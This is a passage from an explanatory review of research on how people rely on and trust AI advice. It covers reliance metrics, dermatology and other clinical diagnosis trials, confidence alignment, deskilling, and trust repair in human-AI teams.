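Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. A person who could always tell whether the AI was right would score 1 on both.

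In the hotel-review experiment, 199 participants each judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. These explanations raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, a borderline significant increase, and RSR hardly changed. The explanations had no measurable effect on trust, so a trust questionnaire would have missed any effect they had on behaviour.

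The two ratios fit the earlier calculation of when a team does better than the system alone. Let CA be the number of cases that count towards RAIR and IA the number that count towards RSR. If nothing changes in the cases where the person and the AI agreed, the two together beat the AI alone when

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA.

Readers who compare studies have to check each study's definitions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows how labels differ when a person replaces their own wrong answer with the AI's right one. Researchers who don't consider the person's first answer call this "appropriate reliance", Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, and a third approach, which studies how far technology dominates people's decisions, calls it "beneficial over-reliance".

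Asking for a first answer also changes the task. People who have already given an answer may be less willing to change it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered RAIR in their experiment. The ratios therefore only approximate how doctors behave in a clinic where they normally see the advice right away.

### An experiment with dermatologists

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used this design in a web-based experiment with 223 dermatologists, most of whom they recruited through the German professional association. The participants averaged 15.5 years of experience. Each saw 24 sets of skin lesion images and rated each set on a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malignant"). The AI's answer then appeared on a similar slider, without an explanation,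 and the dermatologist could change her own rating.

The researchers simulated the AI. They made its advice wrong for 5 randomly chosen lesions out of the 24 and told participants that the AI was 80 percent accurate. Participants did not learn which advice was wrong until the end.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 | 1,245 |
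| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 | 543 |

RAIR was 139/1,384, or 10.04 percent, and RSR was 487/569, or 85.6 percent. The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from about 64 to 65 percent, although they would have been right about 79 percent of the time if they had always followed the AI. The AI was right in 1,384 cases that they had first got wrong, and they did not use its answer in 1,245 of them. They abandoned only 82 right answers because of wrong advice. These counts rule out two explanations that the small gain alone would leave open, that the AI could rarely have corrected the dermatologists and that it helped and misled them about equally often.

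Without the dermatologists' first answers, the same data would suggest the opposite conclusion. The final answer was wrong in 625 (56 percent) of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice, which looks like overreliance. But in 543 of those 625 cases, the dermatologist had been wrong before seeing the advice.

The ratios also cast doubt on how well the dermatologists could tell good advice from bad. They switched in 10 percent of the cases in which the AI could have corrected them and in 14 percent of those in which it could have misled them. Küper and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice. They base this on the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between her first answer and the advice. For example, someone who moves from 30 to 40 when the AI says 80 has a weight of 0.2. The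 average weight was about 0.1 for both correct and wrong advice, and the difference, though statistically significant, was very small.

The scoring may explain part of the conflict. Küper and colleagues counted any answer from 41 to 60 as wrong, whatever the lesion was. A dermatologist who moved into this middle range from a right answer counted as misled, while one who moved into it from the wrong side of the scale counted as having ignored good advice. This lowers both ratios, so 10 percent probably understates how much the correct advice influenced people.

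### Who relied on the AI

Dermatologists who trusted the system more had higher RAIR and lower RSR, as in the hotel-review experiment. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24 percent of the variance in RAIR and 21 percent in RSR, but their test statistics imply about 6 and 4 percent. The larger figures seem to be unsquared correlations.

A general tendency to trust technology had the same two effects, apparently because it raised trust in this system. More experienced dermatologists trusted the system less, accepted less of its correct advice and rejected its wrong advice more often. The AI improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points among those with up to five years of experience and by 1.1 points among the rest, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Interest in technology, a sense of control over it and enjoyment of demanding mental tasks predicted neither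 trust nor reliance.

The researchers inferred confidence from how close the first answer was to either end of the scale. Higher confidence was associated with being right and with resisting wrong advice, but it had no significant relation to RAIR.

These are weak grounds for predicting how a particular doctor will behave. Each participant averaged only about six cases that counted towards RAIR and between two and three that counted towards RSR, so individual scores depended heavily on chance. The researchers also measured trust after the task, so it is unclear whether people followed the AI because they trusted it or came to trust it because they had followed it.

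### Outcome or expectation

Whether a case counts towards RAIR or RSR depends on who turned out to be right, which the person could not know when she decided. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues that it is the wrong standard. In the paper's example, an AI makes the same prediction for two loan applications with identical details, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, following the AI was appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart.

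They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it is more likely than she is to be right. This standard requires researchers to specify what information the person should have used. She might know only the AI's past accuracy, or she might also know that it does badly on certain kinds of cases or rarely raises a false alarm.

The dermatologists' results look different by this standard. In cases where either the AI or the dermatologist was initially right and the other was wrong, the AI was right 71 percent of the time. A dermatologist who knew only this should have followed the AI in all of them, which would have given her an RSR of 0, normally a sign of blind trust. But participants knew only the AI's accuracy and were not told their own. A dermatologist with good reason to think she classified 90 percent of such images correctly would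 have had good reason to keep her answers. Judging whether the group's reluctance was reasonable would therefore require evidence about their self-trust, which the two ratios do not provide.

Even perfect ratios do not guarantee good decisions. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, two people can always tell whether an AI is right and rely on it whenever it is, but it is right only 10 percent of the time. Alone, one person is 80 percent accurate and the other 50 percent. With the AI's help, they reach only 82 and 55 percent.

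### The wrong rate and the wrong cases

A person can follow an AI too often, too rarely, or at the right rate but in the wrong cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)*, adding explanations raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Such a score can rise just because people follow a mostly accurate system more often.

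Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the two faults separately. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI, and compare her score with three others:

- The baseline, R₀, is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's first answers, whichever is higher.
- The benchmark, R, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each party is to be right, and chooses between them.
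- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best expected score for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

If B is the person's actual score, then

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀),

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀).

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI at the wrong rate, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. Both are shares of the maximum gain the person and the AI could achieve by working together. The score can weight some errors more heavily than others, so a clinic can penalize a missed melanoma more than a needless biopsy.

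Suppose two doctors each disagree with a system about 100 moles, and there are only two possible diagnoses. The system is right about 40 of the 50 moles on the trunk and 15 of the 50 under fingernails, and nothing else distinguishes the cases. Always following the system gives 55 right answers, which is the baseline. The ideal decision-maker follows the system for moles on the trunk and the doctor for those under fingernails, and gets 40 + 35 = 75 right.

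| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk moles on which she follows the system | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Nail moles on which she follows the system | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Reliance level | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Expected right answers | 57 | 57 | 75 |
| Best score at that reliance level | 67 | 57 | 75 |
| Reliance loss | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| Discrimination loss | 50% | 0% | 0% |
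| RAIR | 75% | 29% | 73% |
| RSR | 36% | 91% | 78% |

The two doctors are equally accurate but need different help. Doctor B already knows where the system is weak and only needs to trust it more on the trunk. Telling Doctor A to trust the system less would recover at most 8 of the 18 right answers she is missing. She also needs to learn that it does badly on nails. The last two rows show the effect of judging by outcome. The ideal decision-maker makes no avoidable mistakes, yet scores well below 100 percent on both ratios.

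Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had tested explanations on people answering law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that the explanations had not improved results because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so showing participants when it was likely to fail would have helped more than lowering their general trust.

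In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. The third, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, compared people who answered before seeing the AI's advice with people who saw it from the start. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking people to answer first, as the judge-advisor design does, may therefore change the behaviour that researchers use the design to measure.

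The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different, as with photographs or text, because there are no identical cases from which to estimate who is likely to be right. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the recorded outcome of each case as certain. This gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, which brings back part of the problem with judging by outcome. The researchers also grouped similar cases to get a more cautious benchmark, and report that repeating the analysis this way confirmed their conclusions.

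The method also requires the person to choose one of the two answers, so it does not cover a dermatologist who moves her estimate halfway towards the system's. A high discrimination loss does not show whether the person misjudged the system or themselves.

### Scoring an AI system's reliance on a person

Schemmer and colleagues define their ratios only for a person who relies on an AI, but the same formulas can be extended to an AI that relies on a person. The system answers, sees the doctor's answer, and then answers again. Its reliance on her is measured by how often it switches to her answer when its first answer was wrong and hers was right. Its self-reliance is measured by how often it keeps its first answer when that answer was right and hers was wrong.

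Suppose a system classifies 1,000 moles, consulting a doctor before it gives each final answer. In 100 cases its first answer is wrong and the doctor is right, and it switches to her answer in 90 of them. In another 200 its first answer is right and the doctor is wrong, and it keeps its answer in only 60. Its reliance on her is 90 percent and its self-reliance is 30 percent. It gains 90 right answers and loses 140, so consulting her lowers its accuracy by 5 percentage points. A developer who tested only whether the system accepted corrections would think it was doing well.

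A system that hands cases over does not give a second answer, but a developer can count each handover as a switch to the other party's answer. To do this, the developer needs both parties' answers on every case, including those the system would normally keep.

Some difficulties with human participants are easier to avoid when testing an AI system. A developer can give the system the same mole in two separate sessions, one with the doctor's opinion and one without, so that its earlier answer can't influence the second. Whether the system can see its earlier answer in the test has to match how the clinic will use it, because Gemma, the language model in the latitude experiments, switched answers more than twice as often when its first answer was hidden.

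The objection to judging by outcome also applies when an AI system relies on a person. A system that defers to a doctor who is nearly always right will sometimes adopt her rare mistakes, which will make its self-reliance look poor. The developer can present the same opinions as coming from doctors with different track records and check whether the system defers more often to the more reliable ones. The developer can then use Guo and colleagues' two losses to tell whether the system defers too often overall or to the wrong doctors.

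## How trust changes as the team works together

A reliance score covers one set of cases, but the judgements behind it keep changing. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who first accepts an AI assistant's suggestions to save time, checks them more carefully after finding mistakes, and relaxes again once the assistant proves reliable. Only her trust in the AI changes in this example, but the other three judgements can change too, and a change in one can cause a change in another.

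### The system's confidence and the person's

When two people make decisions together and each can see how confident the other is, their confidence levels tend to converge. Psychologists call this confidence alignment and attribute it to imitation, some of it unconscious. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's confidence also aligns with an AI system's.

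In one experiment, 270 people predicted incomes in three stages of 40 tasks each. They worked alone, then with an AI that showed its confidence, then alone again. The AI acted as an adviser, an equal partner or a decision-maker supervised by the participant, and some participants learned immediately whether each decision was right. Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's in the second stage and remained aligned with it in the third. Immediate feedback weakened the effect. The third stage was part of the same experiment, so the result does not show whether the shift would last for weeks.

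When people's confidence moves closer to an AI system's, they become more or less sure without becoming more accurate. An overconfident doctor who works with a cautious system might become better calibrated, but a well-calibrated doctor would become worse calibrated. Li and colleagues add that if the doctor's and the system's confidence become too similar, comparing them will no longer show which is better at which cases.

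The simplest rule, following whoever is more confident, may still work after some alignment. If a dermatologist's confidence moves halfway towards the system's on every mole, she remains more confident wherever she was before. But a clinic that corrects only the system's figures can go wrong. Suppose she is right about 80 percent of certain moles and would report 80 percent confidence without alignment. The system is right about 75 percent of them but reports 60 percent, so the clinic's program corrects its figure to 75. Before alignment, the program compares 80 with 75 and follows her. After alignment, she reports 70, so the program follows the system, which is less accurate.

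Asking for her confidence before she sees the system's would not fully prevent this, because the effect persisted in tasks that participants did alone. The program would also need to use recent cases to correct her confidence figures.

The system's accuracy can also affect a user's self-trust. Li and colleagues cite a study by Chong and others in which people lost confidence in themselves when their AI adviser got worse, because the bad advice led to more joint errors and they received negative feedback on those errors. People also accept AI advice more readily when they are less sure of themselves, so a failing system could make its user rely on it more. If her trust in the system falls from 0.80 to 0.70 while her self-confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.60, the gap between the two, which predicts reliance, doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

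### Feeling trusted or distrusted

People also react to how much they think others trust them. Xie and Zhou (2025), in *Bidirectional Human-Machine Trust in Emerging Human-Machine Relationships*, put this reaction at the centre of a three-stage model. Dispositional trust is what each party starts with, which for a machine mostly reflects its designers' assumptions about users. Perceived trust forms as the two interact, and includes both how each party interprets the other's behaviour and how much each believes the other trusts it. Behavioural trust is what they then do, such as handing over a task or taking advice. In this model, one party's trust affects the other mainly through perceived trust. For example, a system's low trust in a doctor cannot change her behaviour until something it does makes her suspect that the system doesn't trust her.

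Much of the evidence comes from workplaces. Xie and Zhou cite a study by Lau and Lam in which employees' performance and attitudes depended more on whether they felt their supervisor trusted them than on whether they trusted the supervisor. They also cite work by Xie and others on self-driving cars and other AI systems. When a machine rejected people's suggestions, they felt that it did not trust them and became less willing to use it. Feeling distrusted may not have been the cause, since a machine that rejects a suggestion also denies people what they asked for. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing a refusal that implies doubt about the driver with one that has another obvious reason, such as a closed road.

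If the model is right, even accurate artificial trust can have bad effects. Suppose a system correctly estimates that a dermatologist is weak on fingernail moles and sends them to her colleague. She notices, takes offence, and stops answering its requests for second opinions on other moles, which she reads very well. The system now has less evidence about her, and if it counts unanswered requests as failures, its estimate of her on those moles will fall. If the system instead deferred to her on fingernail moles, it would avoid offending her, but patients would get less accurate readings. It would probably be better to keep the estimate accurate and choose carefully what the system shows her about it, for example the results that led to the referral.

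### Losing skill through lack of practice

A person who relies on a system gets less practice at the task. The students who practised with a language model and then did worse without it are one example. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that, in colonoscopies done without AI, endoscopists detected precancerous growths less often after they had begun working with AI than before.

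The study was observational, so something other than exposure to AI may have caused the decline. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. A comparison group of endoscopists who never used the AI would have helped to rule these out. Even if exposure to AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have become used to a warning on the screen and looked less carefully without it, which might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

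A doctor's estimate of her own accuracy can become outdated, and so can the system's estimate of it. Suppose a dermatologist was right about 90 percent of trunk moles when her clinic began leaving them to the system. After two years with little practice, she is right about 82 percent, but nobody has tested her. The system gives a certain mole an 85 percent probability of being benign, and its probabilities are well calibrated. She thinks the mole is malignant. She and the system both still put her accuracy at 90 percent, so both estimates favour following her judgement, although the system is now more likely to be right. The estimates agree because they come from the same old cases, and this agreement makes the mistake harder to notice.

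A clinic might send her randomly chosen trunk moles to keep its records current, and these would also give her practice. But a few cases a month may not be enough to maintain a skill.

### Repairing and dampening trust

A single error can lower trust more than it should. If a system that correctly classifies 95 percent of trunk moles misses one melanoma, the dermatologist may stop trusting it on any trunk mole. Trust repair is what the system or the people responsible for it do to restore trust after a failure, such as admitting the error, explaining its cause or showing how the system has performed since.

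A failure's effect on trust depends partly on what people infer from it. Chen and colleagues report that people usually keep relying on a partner who is capable but occasionally wrong, and quickly stop relying on one they suspect of deception or conflicting aims. After an ordinary mistake, explaining that the photograph was blurred might restore a dermatologist's trust. The same explanation would do little to restore it if she had learned that the manufacturer set the threshold to suit insurers.

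Trust dampening is the deliberate lowering of trust that is too high. A system might warn her that it does badly on fingernail moles, or the clinic might show her some of its failures before she first uses it. Whether her trust should be repaired after an error depends on how high it was before. If she expected the system to be right on 80 percent of fingernail moles, when it is right on 60 percent, and a bad miss lowered her estimate to 62 percent, repairing her trust would undo a useful correction.

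*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* argues that teams should manage trust actively instead of waiting for failures. In search and rescue, its main setting, people's trust in a robot can change even when nothing has gone wrong, for instance because the robot has moved further away. The trust required also changes with the task. A team might trust a robot enough to let it search a building, but not enough to let it choose between watching a building and helping a civilian leave. The paper proposes keeping trust good enough for the current task, which it calls satisficing. The team would estimate trust before and during the mission, then repair, build or dampen it, or give people more control of the robot so that the task requires less trust.

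The last option is needed because trust can be accurate and still too low for a task. The figures below are invented, and all three quantities are given as probabilities of success.

| Person's trust | System's actual reliability | Trust the task requires | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Repair or build trust |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 | Dampen trust and give the person more control |
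| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | Leave trust alone and give the person more control |

In the third row, a team that aimed only for enough trust to cooperate would try to raise trust and end up with overtrust. Satisficing is therefore safe only if the team also tracks what the system can do.

The proposal is an outline. Trust is difficult to measure during a mission, and the proposed signs include where people look and how closely people and robots coordinate their movements. Xie and Zhou make a similar suggestion for self-driving cars, and would use the same data to estimate both the driver's trust in the car and the car's trust in the driver. But a driver who is slow to take the wheel may trust the car or may be tired. The car should probably intervene sooner if the driver is tired, so misjudging the reason could be dangerous.

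Common training methods may also discourage dampening. Chen and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's preferences between single responses. Users may like a confident answer better than a warning even when the warning would lead to better work later. Chen and colleagues would instead train the system to maximise

E[Σ*ₜ* *r*(*xₜ*, *aₜ*ᴴ, *aₜ*ᴬᴵ; history)],

where *xₜ* is the situation at step *t*, *aₜ*ᴴ and *aₜ*ᴬᴵ are what the person and the AI do, and the reward *r* depends on their joint result and on what has happened so far. A warning that annoys the dermatologist today could then earn its cost back if it leads her to catch a melanoma next month. The formula leaves open how to measure *r*. Their proposal came out of a workshop with 70 researchers in September 2025, where the barrier that participants named most often was a lack of theory about how people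 and AI interact.

### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

All these methods are based on the idea that a team should try to get trust right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that this aim is too narrow and makes it harder for people and AI systems to adapt to each other.

Their example is a hiker at a fork in a trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust was well calibrated, since the tool was right about the distance, but we can infer little from this about whether she decided well. She might have done better to wait for the fog to lift, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

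Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels of decision: choosing among given options, choosing a strategy for making that choice, and structuring the problem, including its goals and options. Following a recommendation is delegation, which is only one strategy. Others include applying a rule and proceeding in small steps. Researchers who study trust ask whether the delegate should be trusted with the choice, and so assume that delegation was a sensible strategy and that someone has already set out the right options.

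They accept that calibration works for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which the possible states and their consequences are known. In large-world problems, the states and consequences are partly unknowable, and there may be no correct answer to compare the advice with. The person's goals may also change during the discussion, perhaps because of what the AI system suggests, so the standard for judging the system changes too.

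Whether a mole is malignant is close to a small-world question, because a pathologist can answer it. Whether to operate on a frail patient of ninety-two is a different kind of question, because she may work out what she wants only while discussing it. If a system recommends operating with 90 percent confidence, she can't tell what it is confident about. The system might be more useful if it helped her and her doctor list the options and say what matters to her.

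Benk and Sokol offer a conceptual argument and no new data. They draw on Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, who thought it ridiculous to apply his theory to large-world problems. They also cite Hullman and others, who found that studies of AI-assisted decisions often don't fully specify the decision problem. The experiment on confidence alignment lends some support to Benk and Sokol's claim that an AI system can shift the standard by which people judge it, but the participants changed their confidence, not their goals. Nobody has shown that teams adapt worse when they aim for calibrated trust, so "hinders" in the title is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

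Their own, more modest conclusion is that trust matters, but they object to treating its calibration as a general-purpose goal. Some questions of trust would remain even in the kind of collaboration they prefer. If the system lists three treatments for the frail patient, her doctor still has to judge whether it has left out a fourth.

### From pairs to teams

A patient with a suspicious mole may deal with a nurse who photographs it, an AI system that classifies the photograph and a doctor who decides what to do. In *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024) searched for research on trust in teams of people and AI systems. They found 186 articles, of which only four considered mutual trust or trust in the team as a whole. They propose that trust develops towards individuals, pairs and the team, and that both people and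 AI systems give and receive it.

| Target of trust | Examples in the clinic |
|---|---|
| An individual | Does the AI classify photographs well? Is the doctor still reliable at the end of a night shift? |
| A pair | Do the doctor and the AI decide well when they disagree? Does the nurse send the AI photographs it can use? |
| The team | Do patients with melanoma get the right treatment in time? |

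In this framework, trust combines a belief about how trustworthy the target is with a belief about the trust relationship. In a team of three, each member judges the other two, which makes six judgements. If each member also judges the two pairs they belong to and the team as a whole, that adds six judgements of pairs and three of the team, for a total of 15, not counting self-trust.

Teammates need to judge a pair separately from its members, because two good members can work poorly together. In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, the AI's advice was right about 79 percent of the time, but the dermatologists who received it were right only about 65 percent of the time. A nurse who knew the AI's accuracy and assumed the doctor's decisions would be at least as accurate would have trusted that pair too much.

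Trust can also spread from one member to another. Ulfert and colleagues suggest that a nurse's distrust of an AI system may affect how far a doctor trusts it. This can help when the nurse has seen failures that the doctor has not. But if the doctor complains to the nurse about a missed melanoma, and a week later the nurse tells her that the system is unreliable, the doctor may mistake her own complaint for a second opinion. Ulfert and colleagues expect the AI system to judge its teammates by direct experience, individual members' recommendations and reputation in the team. It could likewise count one incident twice if it added the nurse's recommendation about a teammate to the team's general opinion.

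The framework covers how trust first forms, and its propositions still need testing. It has no formula for combining the separate judgements into one figure for the team. Ulfert and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to estimate team trust even in all-human teams.

### How a correction looks to an onlooker

Patients also form opinions of the team, usually without the knowledge to check its work. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied people in a similar position in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*. Their 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course and then, depending on the version, found the error in a rule book, found it by asking an AI system to check, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every participant ended up with a valid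 schedule.

Participants who saw the adviser make an error rated his expertise, integrity and benevolence lower, trusted him less and were less willing to use him again. They did not trust the AI significantly more for correcting him. How the AI entered the process did not significantly affect any rating.

In a medical version, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 lay people to imagine they were having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. They watched a simulated technician who made either two errors or none, but whose scan always succeeded in the end. He checked his work against a reference book, asked an AI system to check it, or had an AI system monitor him throughout.

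Across both studies, errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert. Among participants who saw an AI system, errors had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the expert and AI as a team. The researchers did not directly test the difference between those effects, so the results do not prove that the expert lost more trust than the AI did.

The medical study did find that the way the AI entered the process mattered. These are the average ratings of the expert's expertise on a seven-point scale:

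| How the expert's work was checked | Course advising | Ultrasound scan |
|---|---|---|
| By the expert alone | 5.87 | 4.61 |
| By an AI system at the expert's request | 5.67 | 4.99 |
| By an AI system automatically | 5.73 | 5.71 |

In the scan, participants rated the technician as significantly more expert with automatic checking than with either alternative. The study does not show why, but the technician may have looked unsure in the other two versions because he had to stop and consult a book or the AI, even when he had made no mistake. If so, a hospital that lets staff decide when to ask an AI system for help may discourage them from asking in front of patients.

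The onlookers were right to think less of an expert who made mistakes, but they may have missed some evidence about the AI. When the technician makes no errors, a system that approves everything looks as good as a careful one, so catching two errors should have raised their trust in the AI. Perhaps they already trusted it too much for their ratings to rise, or could not tell whether its corrections were right. The AI was never wrong in either experiment, so neither shows how a patient would react if it "corrected" an expert who had been right.

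## Clinicians and AI systems making a diagnosis together

Clinicians who judge a case with an AI system's help usually do better than clinicians without it, but seldom better than the system alone. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 52 studies in clinical settings and concluded that these teams rarely outperform both the clinician and the AI system working alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, most of which reported benefits from teamwork. It also found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than what happened to patients.

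### Whether the doctor answers first

Liu and colleagues compared simultaneous review, in which the clinician sees the case and the AI's output together, with sequential review, in which she makes her own judgement before seeing the output. Simultaneous review brought larger benefits, which is some evidence against the advice that doctors should commit to a diagnosis before looking at the AI's answer.

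One possible explanation is that people who have not yet answered follow the AI more often. This would help whenever the AI is the better judge, even if they were no better at telling good advice from bad. For example, a doctor might be right about 70 percent of cases and make errors that are independent of the AI's. When she answers first, she might keep her answer in 90 percent of the disagreements in which she is right and 80 percent of those in which she is wrong. When she sees the AI's answer at once, she might give the answer she would have reached alone in only 70 and 60 percent of these cases, respectively.

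| | Team accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Team accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| She answers first | 73.4% | 70.8% |
| She sees the AI's answer at once | 75.4% | 68.8% |

If this is what happened, the advantage of simultaneous review would disappear with a weaker AI.

Liu and colleagues found that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. Juniors may make more of the mistakes that an AI can correct, which would explain the difference. The experiment with dermatologists described earlier found no significant difference by experience, but the AI helped everyone so little that a difference would have been hard to detect.

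Some teams do perform better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020), pathologists graded prostate cancers under the microscope, and their median performance with AI was higher than the AI's own. In *Explainable Anatomy-Guided AI for Prostate MRI* (2025), clinicians scored 72 percent alone, the AI scored 75 percent, and clinicians with the AI scored 77 percent. Time per case fell from 5.3 to 3.1 minutes with the AI. The trial was simulated, and the two-point lead over the AI is small. Such a gain is also easier to achieve when the clinicians and the AI are about equally accurate alone, as they were here.

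### When the AI gives wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than it deserves. They recruited physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 of them diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70 percent of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

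According to Patel, who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*, the errors affected three of the six cases, and physicians who got the faulty suggestions averaged 73.3 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent in the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was also right less often, by 18.3 percentage points. Patel puts the overall reduction at 14 points. The two averages differ by only 11.6 points, so the 14-point figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between physicians or cases.

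The average over all six cases understates the gap between the groups in the three cases with errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap on the faulty ones was about 23 points. The physicians had trained in using AI, did not have to consult it and could reject its suggestions, but this was not enough to protect them from the errors.

Both groups had access to the AI, although Patel describes the gap between them as the effect of exposure to AI. The trial compared faulty advice with error-free advice and had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice. If physicians would have scored 78 percent unaided, for example, good advice raised their scores by 6.9 points and faulty advice lowered them by 4.7. The unaided score is unknown, and it may not even lie between the two groups' averages.

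Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not automation bias. A mislabelled blood sample or a mistaken colleague would also have lowered the physicians' scores, without any bias towards machines. To show automation bias, researchers would have to give some physicians the same wrong suggestions from a human consultant or a textbook, and find that these physicians accepted them less often than those who received them from an AI. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues, in which physicians believed false labels from an AI, also lacked this comparison.

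The objection is also relevant to whether the physicians over-relied on the advice at all. They had no reason to expect errors in half the cases, so whether they should have caught a particular error depends on how plainly it contradicted the patient's history or test results. Accepting a plainly contradicted suggestion was careless, whoever made it, but if the contradiction was not plain, their low scores reflect the quality of the advice more than their own judgment.

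The right remedy depends on why doctors accept wrong AI suggestions, even though the patient is misdiagnosed either way. Warning doctors that they defer too readily to AI in particular makes sense only if they do. If they cannot tell which suggestions are wrong, they need information about the specific case.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested a remedy that supplied this kind of information. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI judged six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Some physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating of its likely accuracy with a coloured traffic light. These physicians scored significantly higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested both additions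 together, so it does not show which one helped, but the earlier experiments on income predictions suggest it was the rating for each case.

The rating was the average score from three language models of different families. Such a check may be better at catching errors that researchers insert than errors a model makes by itself. There is no particular reason for other models to share an inserted error, but when a model makes its own mistake, perhaps because the case resembles a more common disease, models trained on similar text may well make the same mistake and show a green light.

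### When the AI is right and the doctor gains little

The best-known example of the opposite problem is the randomised trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Physicians diagnosed written cases with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) later used the same cases and scoring, and summarises the earlier results. Physicians with conventional resources alone had a median score of 74 percent, and adding the language model did not significantly improve this. The model alone had a median of 92 percent.

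Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians lacked skill and experience in prompting. About a third had not used generative AI before. The physicians may have seen right answers and rejected them, but if poor prompting was the problem, many may never have seen the answers that the model gave when it worked alone. If a doctor asks a model one narrow question and gets a narrow reply that leaves out the right diagnosis, her missing that diagnosis is not a case of under-reliance.

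Everett and colleagues removed much of this difficulty. They wrote instructions that turned GPT-4 into a system for joint diagnosis and showed participants how to paste the whole case into it. The system produced its own analysis, then listed its diagnoses and the clinician's in a table, marked where they agreed and criticised each one. Clinicians could then discuss the case with it. Seventy American physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training, completed up to six cases in an hour. The AI gave its opinion first in one group, and the clinician did in the other.

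| Who made the diagnosis | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their opinion before the AI | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of working with the AI were significantly better than conventional resources. Neither differed significantly from the AI alone, but the researchers scored only 30 of the AI's own answers, so the trial could have missed a real difference. (The paper's abstract gives the AI 90 percent, which seems to be the median.)

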